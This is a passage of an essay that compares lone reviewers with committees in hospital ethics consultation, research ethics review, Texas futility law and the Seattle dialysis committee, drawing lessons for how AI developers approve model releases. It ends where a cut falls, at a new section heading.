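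Fox and Stocking also checked the recommendations against published guidelines, but most of the guidelines were too ambiguous to show which recommendations complied. AI developers have a similar problem when a policy requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", since two officers could reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed it.

Respondents to the survey worked alone from a written description, whereas a real consultant can ask the family what the patient used to say about illness. More facts might have brought the answers closer together. The survey is also more than 30 years old, and the profession had no common standards then. On the other hand, people who travel to a conference on ethics consultation are probably better informed than the average committee member.

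Newer evidence suggests consultants still work from very different materials. Kelly Turner and colleagues, in *On What Grounds?* (2025), asked consultants and educators which references they used. Kusterbeck reports that the 95 respondents named 451 different ones. The profession expects recommendations to agree with the literature, but this constrains consultants only weakly if each can choose the literature. The respondents may still share a core of familiar texts, and people who read different books can give the same advice.

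### Whether disagreement is a fault

Some disagreement may be legitimate. Bell and colleagues cite Feder and Firn's argument that consultants should recognise "a plurality of possible 'right' answers", but add that some outcomes are easier to defend than others, for instance because they fit the patient's long-held values. So two consultants could reasonably differ over whether to stop treatment now or wait another month, but a consultant who ignored a clear directive would need a very good reason.

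Hospital staff may be less relaxed about variation between consultants. DeRenzo, an ethicist at the Lynch Center in Washington, recalls frequent discussions of it there over almost 24 years. Her colleagues worried that it threatened the quality of the advice and the respect doctors and administrators had for them. A doctor who gets opposite answers to the same question in March and June will probably stop asking, or ask for the consultant who tends to agree.

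*Which opinion should a clinical ethicist give* lists three choices for a consultant who knows that most colleagues would disagree: give a personal opinion, give the common one, or give both and let the physician choose. Giving both is the most honest, but it lets the physician choose whichever is more convenient. A safety officer who makes the final decision doesn't have that problem, and can put on record that other qualified people would have decided differently, so the board would know where to look more closely.

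### Agreement on the quality of the work

Two consultants can disagree about a patient and both do good work. Whether experts reach the same conclusion is therefore a separate question from whether they agree on what good work looks like. In its October review of Anthropic, for example, METR reached the same conclusion as the company about the level of risk but thought poorly of the argument for it.

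The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, developed the *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool* (ECQAT) to grade ethics consultations. A rater reads the written record of a consultation and considers four elements: the ethics question, the information gathered, the analysis, and the conclusions or recommendations. The rater then gives the whole record one score, from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong).

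Raters often gave the same record different scores. Magnus, in *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, reports 43% agreement on the four-point scale and 74% on whether a record passed. He calls the second figure reasonable, but it is less impressive given that two people who passed half the records at random would agree 50% of the time. Two people who picked each of the four scores at random with equal probability would agree 25% of the time.

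Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues (2018), in *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation*, taught 28 ethics consultants to use the tool in six online sessions. In each session the class rated and discussed one or two records, and the consultants' scores gradually moved closer to experts' scores. They were best at recognising very good and very bad records. The consultants were highly satisfied with the course, but only a minority reached the target of matching the experts at least 80% of the time.

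The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) had similar difficulties in its pilot of portfolio ratings. Raters gave 23 portfolios a fairly wide spread of scores, which shows that they could tell candidates apart but not that they did so correctly. Magnus points out that the raters had inconsistent training. He also thinks ASBH may have been wrong to decide at this stage who had passed, because only those candidates were invited to the next step, an oral examination. To test whether the portfolio scores were valid, ASBH also needed to see how low scorers did in the examination.

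Written records also leave out much of what consultants do. Nadolny, Nowak and colleagues (2021) applied the tool to 21 German records in *Quality Assessment of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, taking an average of 11 minutes per record. They found that raters who expect different amounts of detail may reach different scores, and that the tool misses communication, which may be the most important part of the job. A consultant who calmed a furious family but wrote only three lines about it would score badly. Reviewers of AI risk reports face the opposite problem, because a developer can write 186 careful pages about safeguards that work less well than the report suggests.

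### Three committees and the same 18 files

None of this tests whether committees agree with one another. The best evidence on that comes from *research ethics committees*, which decide whether a proposed study, such as a drug trial, may go ahead, and don't advise on the care of individual patients. Their decisions are binding, and they work mostly from a file. In both respects they are closer to a group that approves AI releases than hospital ethics services are.

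In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making* (2006), Angell, Sutton and colleagues compared the three committees in one English health region. Between February 2004 and February 2005, all three reviewed the same 18 applications. Each application had a lead committee, and the applicant received only that committee's decision. The other two reviewed it as an unlabelled dummy among their ordinary work, though members may sometimes have guessed that it was one.

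A committee could approve an application, reject it, find it outside its remit, or give a provisional answer, meaning it wanted changes or more information. The three committees gave the same answer on 11 of the 18 applications, and two of the three agreed on another six. One committee rejected the remaining application, another wanted changes, and the third found it outside its remit.

The three committees agreed on 11 of the 18 applications, but ten of those 11 decisions were provisional. They agreed much less about what to reject. Six applications were rejected by at least one committee, but only one of the six was rejected by all three. The third committee rejected five and the others two each, so the outcome for a doubtful study could depend on which committee received it.

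Provisional answers were so common that the committees would often have agreed by chance. If we count the single approval as provisional, as Angell and colleagues did, any two committees gave matching answers about 76% of the time. They would have matched about 66% of the time if the same mix of answers had been handed out at random. *Kappa*, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was only 0.286.

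That figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 18 applications. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.73, so the committees may have done no better than chance or may have agreed quite well. They agreed on five of the six studies that only took measurements, but on only two of the five that changed patients' treatment. These numbers are too small to show that committees agree least about the studies that can do the most harm, though it would be worrying if they did. The paper declares that Angell also worked as the committees' administrator and chose the applications.

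A follow-up, *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007), compared the 54 letters that the committees wrote about these applications. The committees most often raised problems with informed consent, followed by scientific design. Britain's health service has since run more than 20 exercises in which several committees review one application. The committees' decisions have become more consistent, but the reasons in their minutes still vary widely. If one committee rejects a study because of its consent form and another because of its statistics, a researcher can learn little from their agreement about how the next study will fare.

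These two studies do not establish that committees are more consistent than consultants, because neither Fox and Stocking nor Angell and colleagues gave the same cases to both individuals and committees. The kinds of case also differed, since Fox and Stocking designed theirs with conflicting wishes and Angell and colleagues used ordinary applications.

A defender of the committees could reply that applicants are entitled to a fair procedure, not to the same answer everywhere. This is a good argument where reasonable people differ about values, but a weaker one where a committee has overlooked something. An applicant usually can't tell which has happened.

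### Why a group can be steadier than a person

There is still a good mathematical reason to expect a group to be more consistent than one person. Suppose several reviewers each estimate the chance that criminals will misuse a new model. Their estimates contain random errors with variance σ², which measures how widely the errors scatter. The correlation ρ measures how far the reviewers err together, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they all make the same error. If *n* reviewers average their estimates, the variance of the error in the average is:

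σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Averaging the judgments of *n* reviewers divides the variance of the independent part of their errors by *n* but does not reduce the part they share. With five reviewers whose errors are uncorrelated, the variance falls to 0.2σ². If one reviewer is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the average of the five is typically wrong by about 4.5. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6σ², and the typical error is 7.7 points.

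Adding members can't fix this. At the same correlation, the typical error is 8.2 points with three reviewers and 7.2 with 20. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few people, which supports the small teams that most hospitals use. An AI developer with five reviewers would gain more by replacing one with someone from a different background than by adding 15 similar colleagues.

The formula also helps to explain how committees can disagree with one another even though each is a group. Members of one committee share a chair, habits and a memory of past cases. These lead members to make the same errors, which don't average out within the committee and differ from those of other committees. The English committee that rejected five applications may have had a stricter tradition.

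### What different approval rules get wrong

Most release decisions end in a yes or a no, so it matters how the company combines its reviewers' judgments. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe model and a 20% chance of rejecting a safe one. A lone officer then wrongly approves 20% of unsafe models. If reviewers judge independently, a majority vote of five wrongly approves only 5.8%, because at least three must be wrong about the same model. Requiring two reviewers to both approve lowers this to 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but it also blocks 36% of safe models (1 − 0.8²), because either reviewer can reject one by mistake.

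The last two columns of the table show the results when the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5. In this case, the judges all reach the same verdict for the same reason half the time and judge independently the other half.

| Rule | Unsafe models approved (independent) | Safe models blocked (independent) | Unsafe models approved (correlation 0.5) | Safe models blocked (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
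| One officer | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 5.8% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Two required approvals | 4% | 36% | 12% | 28% |
| Unanimity among five | 0.03% | 67% | 10% | 44% |

Requiring all five judges to approve a release looks very good if the judges err independently and the company cares only about preventing unsafe releases. But the rule also blocks two-thirds of safe models, which would soon put the company under pressure to change the rule or the judges. If the judges share some of their errors, unanimity still lets through one unsafe model in ten. If all five always make the same error, the error rate returns to 20% under every rule.

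The choice between a majority of five and two required approvals depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to block a safe one. If 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe and the judges are independent, requiring two approvals stops about two more unsafe models than the majority rule does, but blocks about 270 more safe ones. That is worth it only if releasing an unsafe model is at least roughly 150 times as bad as blocking a safe one. It isn't that bad for a model that sometimes gives bad tax advice, but it might well be for one that could help someone start an epidemic, especially since a blocked model usually gets another chance after more work.

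Anthropic's arrangement seems to resemble the rule requiring two approvals, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together. But they read the same report and the same criticism of it, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. OpenAI's board committee could provide a second required approval after the chief executive's, if it examines every important release and gets some of its information from sources other than the chief executive's.

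Real judges also change their standards to suit the rule. A reviewer who knows that four others must approve may read the file less carefully, or may reject anything doubtful because somebody else can take the blame for the delay. The 20% error rate could then rise as the group grows, and the table would be too favourable to committees.

### What discussion does to a group

The calculations also leave out the discussion that committee members have before they decide. Discussion can help when one member knows something the others don't. It can also make the group's view more extreme than its members' views were at the start, which psychologists call *group polarisation*.

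James Stoner, then a graduate student at MIT, found an early example in 1961. He asked people how much risk somebody should take in an imaginary dilemma, such as whether to leave a secure job for a promising new company. After discussion, groups tended to recommend more risk than their members had recommended alone. Later researchers found that groups could also become more cautious, depending on which way most members leaned at first. One explanation is that members hear more arguments for the side most already favour. Another is that they want to be at least as committed to the group's view as everyone else.

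A safety committee won't necessarily be more cautious than a lone officer. If most of its members come from teams that want the launch, discussion may make them more confident about it. A committee of worried security specialists could instead demand safeguards that none of its members would have insisted on alone.

In 2000, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman tested the effect of discussion on more than 3,000 people in over 500 mock juries. Jurors first judged a legal case alone and then deliberated. When they rated how severely to punish a company, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. When they set an award in dollars, the jury's figure was systematically higher than the median of its members' first answers. Discussion also made the awards less predictable than the jurors' individual figures.

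That is the opposite of what the averaging formula predicts. The formula applies to people who judge separately and then combine their answers, whereas in a discussion the first confident speaker can influence everyone else. Dollar awards may be an unusually bad case, because the scale has no upper limit and jurors have little idea what an injury is worth. But reviewers estimating the chance of a catastrophe also have few reference points.

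In a 2011 study by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, participants answering factual questions could see one another's estimates. Even without discussion, the estimates moved closer together, but the group did not become more accurate. A committee may therefore agree quickly because its members have heard one another's guesses rather than because they have found the right answer.

A developer can get some of both benefits by having reviewers write down their judgments and reasons before they meet. The chair then shows everyone the full range of judgments, and the group discusses the largest differences. Each member can revise their judgment afterwards, and the company keeps both versions. If a group of seven begins four to three against a release and ends unanimously in favour, the board should be able to see that and ask why the four changed their minds.

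AI developers could also copy the English experiment by giving one risk file to two groups that don't talk to each other and making only one group's decision binding. This would take some staff time and require strict handling of sensitive details, but comparing a few such pairs of decisions each year would show how much a release depends on who reviews it. As far as outsiders know, no developer has tried this.

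### Agreement on a wrong answer

Even perfect consistency wouldn't show that the decisions were good, since a company that released every model it built would be perfectly consistent. Two groups could agree because they trust the same faulty test, or because both have learned what management wants to hear.

Doctors once largely agreed on a practice that most of their successors rejected. In 1961 Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital, and about 90% preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues put the same questions to doctors at another American hospital in 1977, 97% preferred to tell them. Better treatments may explain part of the change, but doctors had also come to believe that patients had a right to know.

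A researcher who gave identical cases to doctors in 1961 would have found strong agreement, as would a researcher in 1977. In 1961, asking patients could have exposed a problem that comparing doctors with one another could not. Surveys in the 1950s had already found that most patients wanted to be told.

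## Texas hospital committees that could end treatment

The Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999 gave some hospital committees much more than an advisory role. It let a hospital stop a patient's life support against the family's wishes, with legal immunity, if the hospital's own committee agreed with the doctor that the treatment was inappropriate. Tom Mayo, in *Medical futility in Texas* (2014), calls the law's combination of a time limit, a compulsory committee review and probable immunity unique in America. The law gave hospitals a stake in their committees' decisions and critics a reason to ask how independent the committees were.

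### How the 1999 law worked

Suppose the stroke patient whose daughter wanted to keep her on a ventilator had been in a Texas hospital in 2005. The law professor Thaddeus Pope, in *Procedural Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms* (2016), describes the steps that would have followed:

1. The attending doctor refuses the daughter's request and refers the case to the hospital's ethics or medical committee. The doctor can't be a member of that committee.
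2. The hospital gives the daughter at least 48 hours' notice of the meeting, a statement of her rights, and a state list of places that might accept her mother. In December 2016 the list contained three healthcare providers, four law firms and two advocacy groups.
3. The committee meets. The daughter may attend, but the law left open whether she could bring a lawyer or ask questions. The members then usually deliberate in private.
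4. The committee gives her a written explanation of its decision. If it agrees with her, the doctor must try to find another doctor who will continue the treatment.
5. If it agrees with the doctor, the hospital keeps the ventilator on for ten days while it looks for another hospital willing to take the patient.
6. If nobody accepts her in that time, the hospital may stop treatment. Staff who followed the procedure face no civil or criminal liability and no professional discipline.

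The daughter could ask a court for more than ten days, but only by showing that another hospital would probably agree to provide the treatment if she had more time. Under the usual reading of the law, a judge could not consider whether the committee was right.

The committee could not order anyone to stop treatment, and doctors could refuse treatment without going through the procedure. But doctors who did so had to show that they had met the normal standard of care, which is hard to establish in intensive care because practice varies so much. The committee had power because it controlled the safest route to legal immunity. A review group at an AI company would have similar power if its approval protected executives from lawsuits, even if they were free to release a model without it.

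### The 2023 amendment

By 2023 almost everyone involved was unhappy with the law, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023). Groups that had long disagreed supported the bill that amended it. The Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops' *SUPPORT HB 3162* lists the state's hospital and medical associations as supporters alongside Texas Right to Life and the Coalition for Texans with Disabilities.

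The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3162* (2023), in force since 1 September of that year, made these main changes:

- The family gets seven days' notice of the meeting instead of 48 hours, and the hospital must continue treatment for 25 days instead of ten.
- The family can bring close relatives and up to four other people, including a lawyer or a doctor, and can respond to what the hospital presents.
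- The treating doctors must leave before the committee deliberates.
- The committee may not judge the patient's quality of life. It may consider, for example, whether treatment would only prolong dying, cause serious pain that outweighs its benefit, or fall outside the standard of care.
- If another hospital is more likely to accept the patient after surgery to insert a breathing or feeding tube, the current hospital must normally perform it.

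The third change makes it harder for doctors to influence the committee, and the fourth could affect many decisions. A committee is no longer allowed to approve switching off the ventilator on the grounds that life without consciousness has no value. But the procedure still doesn't require any members from outside the hospital, and courts can still only extend the deadline.

*Tex. Health & Safety Code § 166.054*, as reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, also requires the state to publish yearly figures, including the number of committee meetings, the number of patients whose treatment stopped after the waiting period, and patients' race and insurance status. If the state receives fewer than ten reports, it holds the figures over to a later year. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (April 2025) cites the 2023 law as its basis.

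### How often committees agreed with doctors

The largest published survey covers the law's first five years. Martin Smith and colleagues wrote to 409 Texas hospitals and reported the results in 2007. They received 197 usable replies, but only 40 hospitals supplied usable case numbers. Committees at those hospitals had reviewed 256 cases and agreed with the doctors in 178 (70%). The other 78 weren't necessarily decisions against the doctors, because some disputes end when the patient dies or the family changes its mind.

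Pope reports that 78 patients in that survey died before the waiting period was over, 71 families agreed to stop treatment, 30 patients moved to another hospital and eight improved. Another 78 were still alive when the period ended. Hospitals stopped treatment for 33 of them and continued it for 45, even though they had permission to stop. These figures add up to 265, nine more than the number of cases, so some patients were probably counted twice.

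Other hospitals report similar or higher agreement. At Memorial Hermann, a large Houston hospital, the committee agreed with the doctors in 30 of 34 cases (88%) between 2000 and 2013. At Massachusetts General Hospital, which is not subject to the Texas law, a committee agreed with doctors in 75% of such disputes.

Mayo and Robert Fine, a physician at Baylor University Medical Center in Dallas, were the law's main authors, and they presented its early results in *Resolution of futility by due process* (2003). Baylor had 36 disputes over supposedly futile treatment in the first 16 months, and in 29 of them the family soon agreed to stop. Five went through the formal procedure. Three of those families agreed to stop after reading the committee's report, and the other two patients died during the ten-day wait, so the committee appears to have supported the doctors all five times.

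Hospitals seem to use the procedure rarely. In another study, 16 large hospitals reported 974 disputes. Only 65 went through the procedure, and treatment stopped in 27. Hospitals surveyed by the Texas Hospital Association used it 21 times in 2011 and once in 2010, according to an email from the association's spokesman, Lunsford (2014). In 2011 families received an average of 7.9 days' notice, much more than the law then required.

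Pope warns that these counts understate the law's influence, because a family that expects to lose may agree before the hospital starts the procedure. Baylor's figures are consistent with this warning but don't prove it. Baylor recorded 14 disputes in the year before the law and 36 afterwards, a rate of 27 a year, so doctors may have begun to press disputes that they would previously have dropped.

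### Whether high agreement shows capture

A committee that agrees with its colleagues 70% or 88% of the time could be captured, or it could be fair and see mostly clear cases. Suppose doctors at one hospital are right in 80 of every 100 cases they refer. A fair committee that makes no mistakes will agree with them 80 times. If doctors at another hospital are right in only 60, a captured committee that approves all of those and half of the other 40 will also agree 80 times, but 20 of its approvals will be wrong.

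The second explanation, that only clear cases reach the committee, has some support. At the 16 large hospitals, only about one dispute in 15 went through the formal procedure, and doctors have little reason to spend weeks on a case they expect to lose. But the cases that remain after long negotiation may be those with the most determined families rather than the clearest medical facts. Several committee chairs also told Pope that doctors sometimes start the procedure without trying further discussion or mediation.

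Better evidence could separate the two explanations:

- An outside committee could review the same files without knowing the first decision, as research committees in England did. If the outsiders approved far fewer refusals of treatment, the hospital's committee would look biased.
- Researchers could compare hospitals that refer many of their disputes with hospitals that refer few. If selection explains the high agreement, committees that see more of the doubtful cases should disagree with doctors more often.
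- Researchers could check whether committees agree more often when the hospital has money at stake, comparing patients with similar illnesses.
- They could follow patients whose treatment continued after a committee had approved stopping it, like the 45 in the 2007 survey. If many recovered, the committees had been too ready to agree.

Memorial Hermann's figures show why the third comparison needs care. At least seven of the 15 patients whose treatment it stopped had no insurance. This could reflect bias, but a fair committee could produce the same pattern. Other hospitals may be less willing to accept uninsured patients, so more of them would still be at Memorial Hermann when the ten days ran out.

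The law treats the search for another hospital as a kind of second opinion, on the theory that the committee was probably right if no other hospital will take the patient. This is a weak check, since a hospital may refuse because the patient is expensive to treat or because another committee has already ruled against treatment. The hospital treating a baby named Sun Hudson contacted 40 others, and none accepted him. Groups that help families find transfers say that willing hospitals exist, but that ten days is too short to arrange a transfer.

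### The case against insiders

Pope thinks the committees' membership is the law's most serious problem. In the 2007 survey, 56% of hospitals had a separate committee for these reviews, and half of those committees had five members or fewer. Most had only doctors and administrators, and hardly any included someone from the community. Robert Truog, a Harvard physician and ethicist, objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 that the members were unavoidably "insiders". He worried that the committees would become a rubber stamp, particularly for patients with unpopular beliefs.

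*Multi-Institutional Healthcare Ethics Committees* (Pope, 2009) describes cases in which a hospital's interests may have influenced its committee. In Pennsylvania, Hershey Medical Center's committee approved removing three-year-old Brianna Rideout's ventilator, over her parents' objections, the day after her insurance ran out. At Memorial Hermann, Kalilah Roberson-Reese suffered brain damage after her breathing tube fell out, and the hospital started the Texas procedure within days. A court filing on her behalf argued that the hospital had a financial motive and raised questions about the quality of her care.

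Neither case proves that a committee acted for money. Both patients were gravely ill, and an honest committee might have reached the same decision. But nobody outside the hospital had the power to check, and the families had good reason to be suspicious.

Capture can also lead a committee to continue treatment. In a 1997 Wisconsin case, the sister of a 71-year-old woman with severe dementia wanted to withdraw her feeding tube. The nursing facility's ethics committee would agree only if no relative objected, and one did. The state's chief justice criticised the committee for trying to protect the facility from lawsuits. Similarly, a committee at an AI company could approve a release to protect revenue, or block a useful one because its members fear blame.

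The law's supporters reply that the alternatives are worse. Going to court is slow, public and adversarial, and many patients would die before a judge decided. Without immunity, doctors often continue treatment they believe is cruel because they fear a lawsuit. In Relias Media's *Texas act formalizes ethics committee role in disputes*, the drafters defend the procedure as collaborative, and some relatives are relieved when a committee spares them a terrible decision. Fine and Mayo have both accepted that the law could be improved.

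These are good reasons to have a committee, but not to fill it with the hospital's own staff. Pope mostly accepts the case for committees and doesn't want judges to replace them. He proposes that courts check whether a committee followed a fair procedure and had substantial evidence for its decision, roughly as they do when a hospital disciplines its own doctors. He argues more broadly in *The Growing Power of Healthcare Ethics Committees Heightens Due Process Concerns* (2014) that committees with more authority should be more accountable.

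### Committees shared between hospitals

Pope's main solution is for several hospitals to share a committee, so that no hospital controls the decision in its own dispute. He describes four arrangements. In a *network*, hospitals share training but still decide their own cases, which does little about capture. In the *extramural model*, a small hospital sends its cases to a larger hospital's committee or an outside organisation. In the *quasi-appellate model*, each hospital keeps its committee but sends the hardest disputes to a shared one. In the *joint model*, a shared committee handles all the cases.

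Hospitals have tried all of these. Three institutions in Fort Wayne, Indiana, set up a panel for disputes their own committees couldn't settle. It had three representatives from each institution, a local philosophy professor and a lawyer. New Jersey created 15 regional committees to serve nearly 400 long-term care homes, many of which lacked the staff to run a good committee alone. A shared committee can improve expertise as well as independence, because its members see more cases and the institutions split the cost of training.

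In the best example, a hospital recognised its own conflict of interest. Rudolfo Torres was in a coma at Hennepin County Medical Center in Minneapolis, probably because of a mistake in his care there. When his doctors wanted to remove his ventilator, Ronald Cranford, who chaired the hospital's ethics committee, asked the committees of three other hospitals to review the case instead of his own. The Minnesota Supreme Court found their reports useful. This worked because Cranford chose to send the case elsewhere. No rule in Texas required a committee to do so when its own hospital might have harmed the patient.

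Pope answers two objections to shared committees. Richard Saver, a law professor, argues that adding independent directors to company boards hasn't made boards work better, so outsiders may not improve ethics committees either. Pope responds that he is proposing a separate committee rather than adding a few outsiders to the old one. Susan Wolf, another law professor, points out that healthcare staff from the participating hospitals would still dominate a shared committee and protect the hospitals' common interests. Pope replies that there is no evidence of this so far, and that a shared committee would at least reduce the problem.

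Wolf's objection is the stronger one. If hospital A judges hospital B's dispute this month and B judges A's the next, both have a reason to be lenient. Pope describes a similar temptation on research committees, whose members know their colleagues will later review their own studies. Fort Wayne's professor and lawyer reduce this risk, but the hospitals' nine representatives could easily outvote them.

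An outside committee can also depend on its customers, since a hospital that dislikes a decision can take its business elsewhere. Pope considers a committee's wish to keep its member hospitals an advantage because it encourages good work, but it also gives the committee a reason to decide in their favor. An AI developer that pays an outside evaluator creates the same problem unless someone else chooses the evaluator or guarantees the contract. Ontario avoids this problem by sending disputes to an independent public tribunal, the Consent and Capacity Board, whose decisions are binding unless a court overturns them.

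Shared committees are still uncommon. They take time to organise and raise questions about confidentiality and liability, but Pope thinks the main obstacle is that hospitals are content with the present system. Hospitals would also have to agree to give up control of decisions they now make themselves.

### Pressure on one consultant

An ethics consultant who works alone usually also depends on the hospital. A full-time ethicist might report to the chief medical officer or an administrator, and a nurse or physician who gives ethics advice part-time has a manager in another department. Unless a contract or university post protects them, the hospital can generally end their ethics role over advice it disliked without saying so. Reporting to senior doctors makes it harder to question doctors, while reporting to administrators brings the reviewer closer to the people who manage legal risk, as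 Pope notes about committees.

Little evidence has been published on how often hospitals pressure individual consultants. Most of it is argument about incentives, such as Giles Scofield's 1993 article, in which he asks who hires ethics consultants and whom they least want to offend. The lack of evidence doesn't show that pressure is rare. A consultant who softens a recommendation to keep a job has little reason to report it, and if the hospital stops calling a difficult consultant, there may be no incident to report.

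Outsiders can try to sway a committee by pressuring one influential member. In the 1990s, according to Pope's summary of a *Texas Monthly* article, the insurer CIGNA pressured the chair of an ethics committee to stop expensive treatment for James Bland, a patient with advanced AIDS. Bland's estate sued CIGNA.

### Which is easier to capture

Whether a lone consultant or a committee is easier to influence depends on the method. A consultant is probably easier to influence through career and pay, but a committee gives little protection if its members share a manager. The philosopher Daniel Wikler pointed out that an administrator on an ethics committee may control other members' salaries and promotions.

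Mixed duties can have the same effect without any threat. A physician who advises on a colleague's patient may later need that colleague's help, and Anthropic's first two Responsible Scaling Officers (RSOs) also held senior jobs building the models they judged.

*Appointment* is an effective way to control a committee. At Memorial Hermann, the committee that reviewed these disputes had seven members, with a physician as chair. The chief medical officer chose three doctors and the chief nursing officer chose three nurses. If those executives had picked people who already agreed with them, they would not have needed to pressure anyone afterwards. OpenAI's leadership similarly appoints its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). An executive can just as easily choose a compliant individual, but outsiders can more easily examine one person's record than notice a slow change in a committee's membership.

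A hospital can use its budget to weaken either a consultant or a committee. It can cut the consultant's paid hours, or leave volunteer committee members with no time to investigate. The second is harder to notice because the committee still meets and issues decisions.

A committee is often weaker on *information*, because most members depend on what the doctors tell them and may defer to the one colleague who understands the subject. Pope cites a hospital committee that approved taking skin from a six-year-old girl to treat her badly burned identical twin. The other members gave great weight to the opinion of the committee's only surgeon, who supervised the burned girl's surgeon. Replacing those members with outsiders would have made the committee formally more independent, but the outsiders would still have needed another surgeon to tell them whether the committee's surgeon was right.

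## The Seattle dialysis committee and experiments on shared responsibility

In the 1960s a committee in Seattle decided which patients with kidney failure would get dialysis, which could keep them alive. It had much of the independence that critics wanted for the Texas committees, since six of its seven members came from outside medicine. The members also kept their names secret, which made them hard to pressure but meant that no patient could ask any of them to explain a decision.

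In *dialysis*, a machine cleans the blood of someone whose kidneys have failed. Until 1960 doctors could use it only for short periods, because every session destroyed an artery and a vein. Belding Scribner, a physician at the University of Washington, then designed a U-shaped Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm, so nurses could connect the same person to the machine week after week. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2009) reports that the Seattle centre opened in January 1962 with three machines, enough for about nine patients.

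### How the committee chose

Scribner (2002) later described the two stages of selection. A panel of doctors first ruled out anyone medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. A second committee, appointed by the county medical society, then chose among the rest. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

The public learned about the second committee from Shana Alexander (1962), who wrote about it for *Life* magazine. She found that the doctors had offered almost no guidance. "We really dumped it on them," one admitted. The members made up their own rules over the first few meetings:

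- They rejected children and anyone over 45, on the doctors' advice.
- They accepted only residents of Washington State, whose taxes had helped to pay for the research. This ruled out their very first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state.
- They identified patients by number, because they didn't want to know the names.
- They agreed to weigh age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, wealth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential.

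They had no formula for weighing these, and the state official said they had decided on "a virtually intuitive basis".

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. Five candidates competed for two places. One, a housewife from Walla Walla, could not afford to move her family to Seattle. A chemist and an accountant had the best education, but they had also provided for their families, so their deaths would burden society less. The state official objected that this would penalise people for being careful with money. The surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign of character, and the lawyer said faith would help the man endure a lingering death. The labour leader thought a widow with three children would remarry more easily than one with six. After an hour and a half, the members chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

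A patient's chances therefore depended on who else was ill at the time. The chemist might have won a place a month later against weaker competition. Alexander suggested that a candidate could improve his chances by having many children, getting rid of his money and falling ill when few other men were dying of the same disease.

In 1967 David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier attacked the process in a law review article that Sanford quotes at length. They called it an "ethical muddle, and worse", and wrote that the "Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys." They thought the published accounts showed a committee measuring human worth by the values of the middle-class suburbs, so that creative people who didn't conform would lose out.

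Sanders and Dukeminier accepted that wide discretion may have been reasonable while dialysis was an experiment, but argued that once it worked, justice required an open and fair procedure. They weren't sure which procedure was best, but they preferred any of the alternatives they considered, including a lottery, to comparing candidates' social worth case by case. The committee had discussed drawing straws at its first meeting, and the surgeon had nearly voted for it.

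The minister, John Darrah, partly accepted the criticism three decades later. He told the Los Angeles Times in *Questions of Life and Death* that the members were never conscious of favouring middle-class white men, but that a committee with their backgrounds would naturally lean that way. The committee stopped choosing patients in 1971, when there was enough money to treat everyone who was medically eligible. Congress extended federal health insurance to most people with kidney failure the following year.

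### Why the doctors wanted a committee

Scribner's team involved outsiders on principle, because doctors are trained to judge which patients would benefit from dialysis, but not whether a father of six has a better claim to it than a chemist. In 2002, Scribner still held that such choices belong primarily to society, not to doctors alone.

The doctors also wanted protection from their colleagues, who, as word of the treatment spread, begged them to take more patients than they could treat. According to Alexander, the doctors proposed the two-stage system to escape this pressure. The banker on the committee said the members' function was to take the pressure off the doctors, and the housewife called the committee a "buffer".

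A committee that chooses patients arbitrarily still protects the doctors, because somebody else has made the choice. An AI company could likewise create a safety committee partly to make better decisions and partly to protect its executives. One test is whether the executives would still want the committee if they had to defend its decisions themselves.

### What secrecy and numbers did

The surgeon made life-or-death decisions alone nearly every day, so he could compare the two ways of deciding. He told Alexander that he slept better after a committee case than after one of his own, and that he was glad to know the candidates only by number. He still felt "a little sick inside" when he heard that a patient the committee had passed over had died.

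Other members found reasons why the deaths weren't their doing. The lawyer said the rejected patients would have died with or without the committee. Darrah at first refused to serve because he didn't want to play God. He changed his mind when a doctor told him that these people were already dying and the committee would only choose who got a chance to live longer. This was true of the candidates as a group, but if the committee had chosen the accountant over the businessman, the accountant would probably have lived.

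Mary Fite, the housewife, told the Los Angeles Times that the work was "just awful". She hid it from her husband until she had to explain where she was going, and she never told her children. A person can feel responsible without being accountable, or the reverse. Sharing the decision with six others didn't stop Fite from feeling responsible, but nobody outside the room could hold her responsible, which is what accountability normally means.

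The committee met a candidate in person only once, in 1963, when a man it had rejected for being too old came to a meeting with his lawyer and pleaded for his life. The members were so shaken that they broke their age limit and accepted him. It is hard to blame them, but other patients over the limit had no chance to plead in person. Keeping patients anonymous had made the members more consistent, but it had also made it easier for them to say no.

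The members also depended on case histories written by each candidate's own doctor, and some doctors wrote better than others. The committee decided to hire a social worker, a vocational counsellor and a psychiatrist to investigate. Alexander wondered whether these three would then make the real choice and the committee would merely approve it.

### The argument against hospital committees

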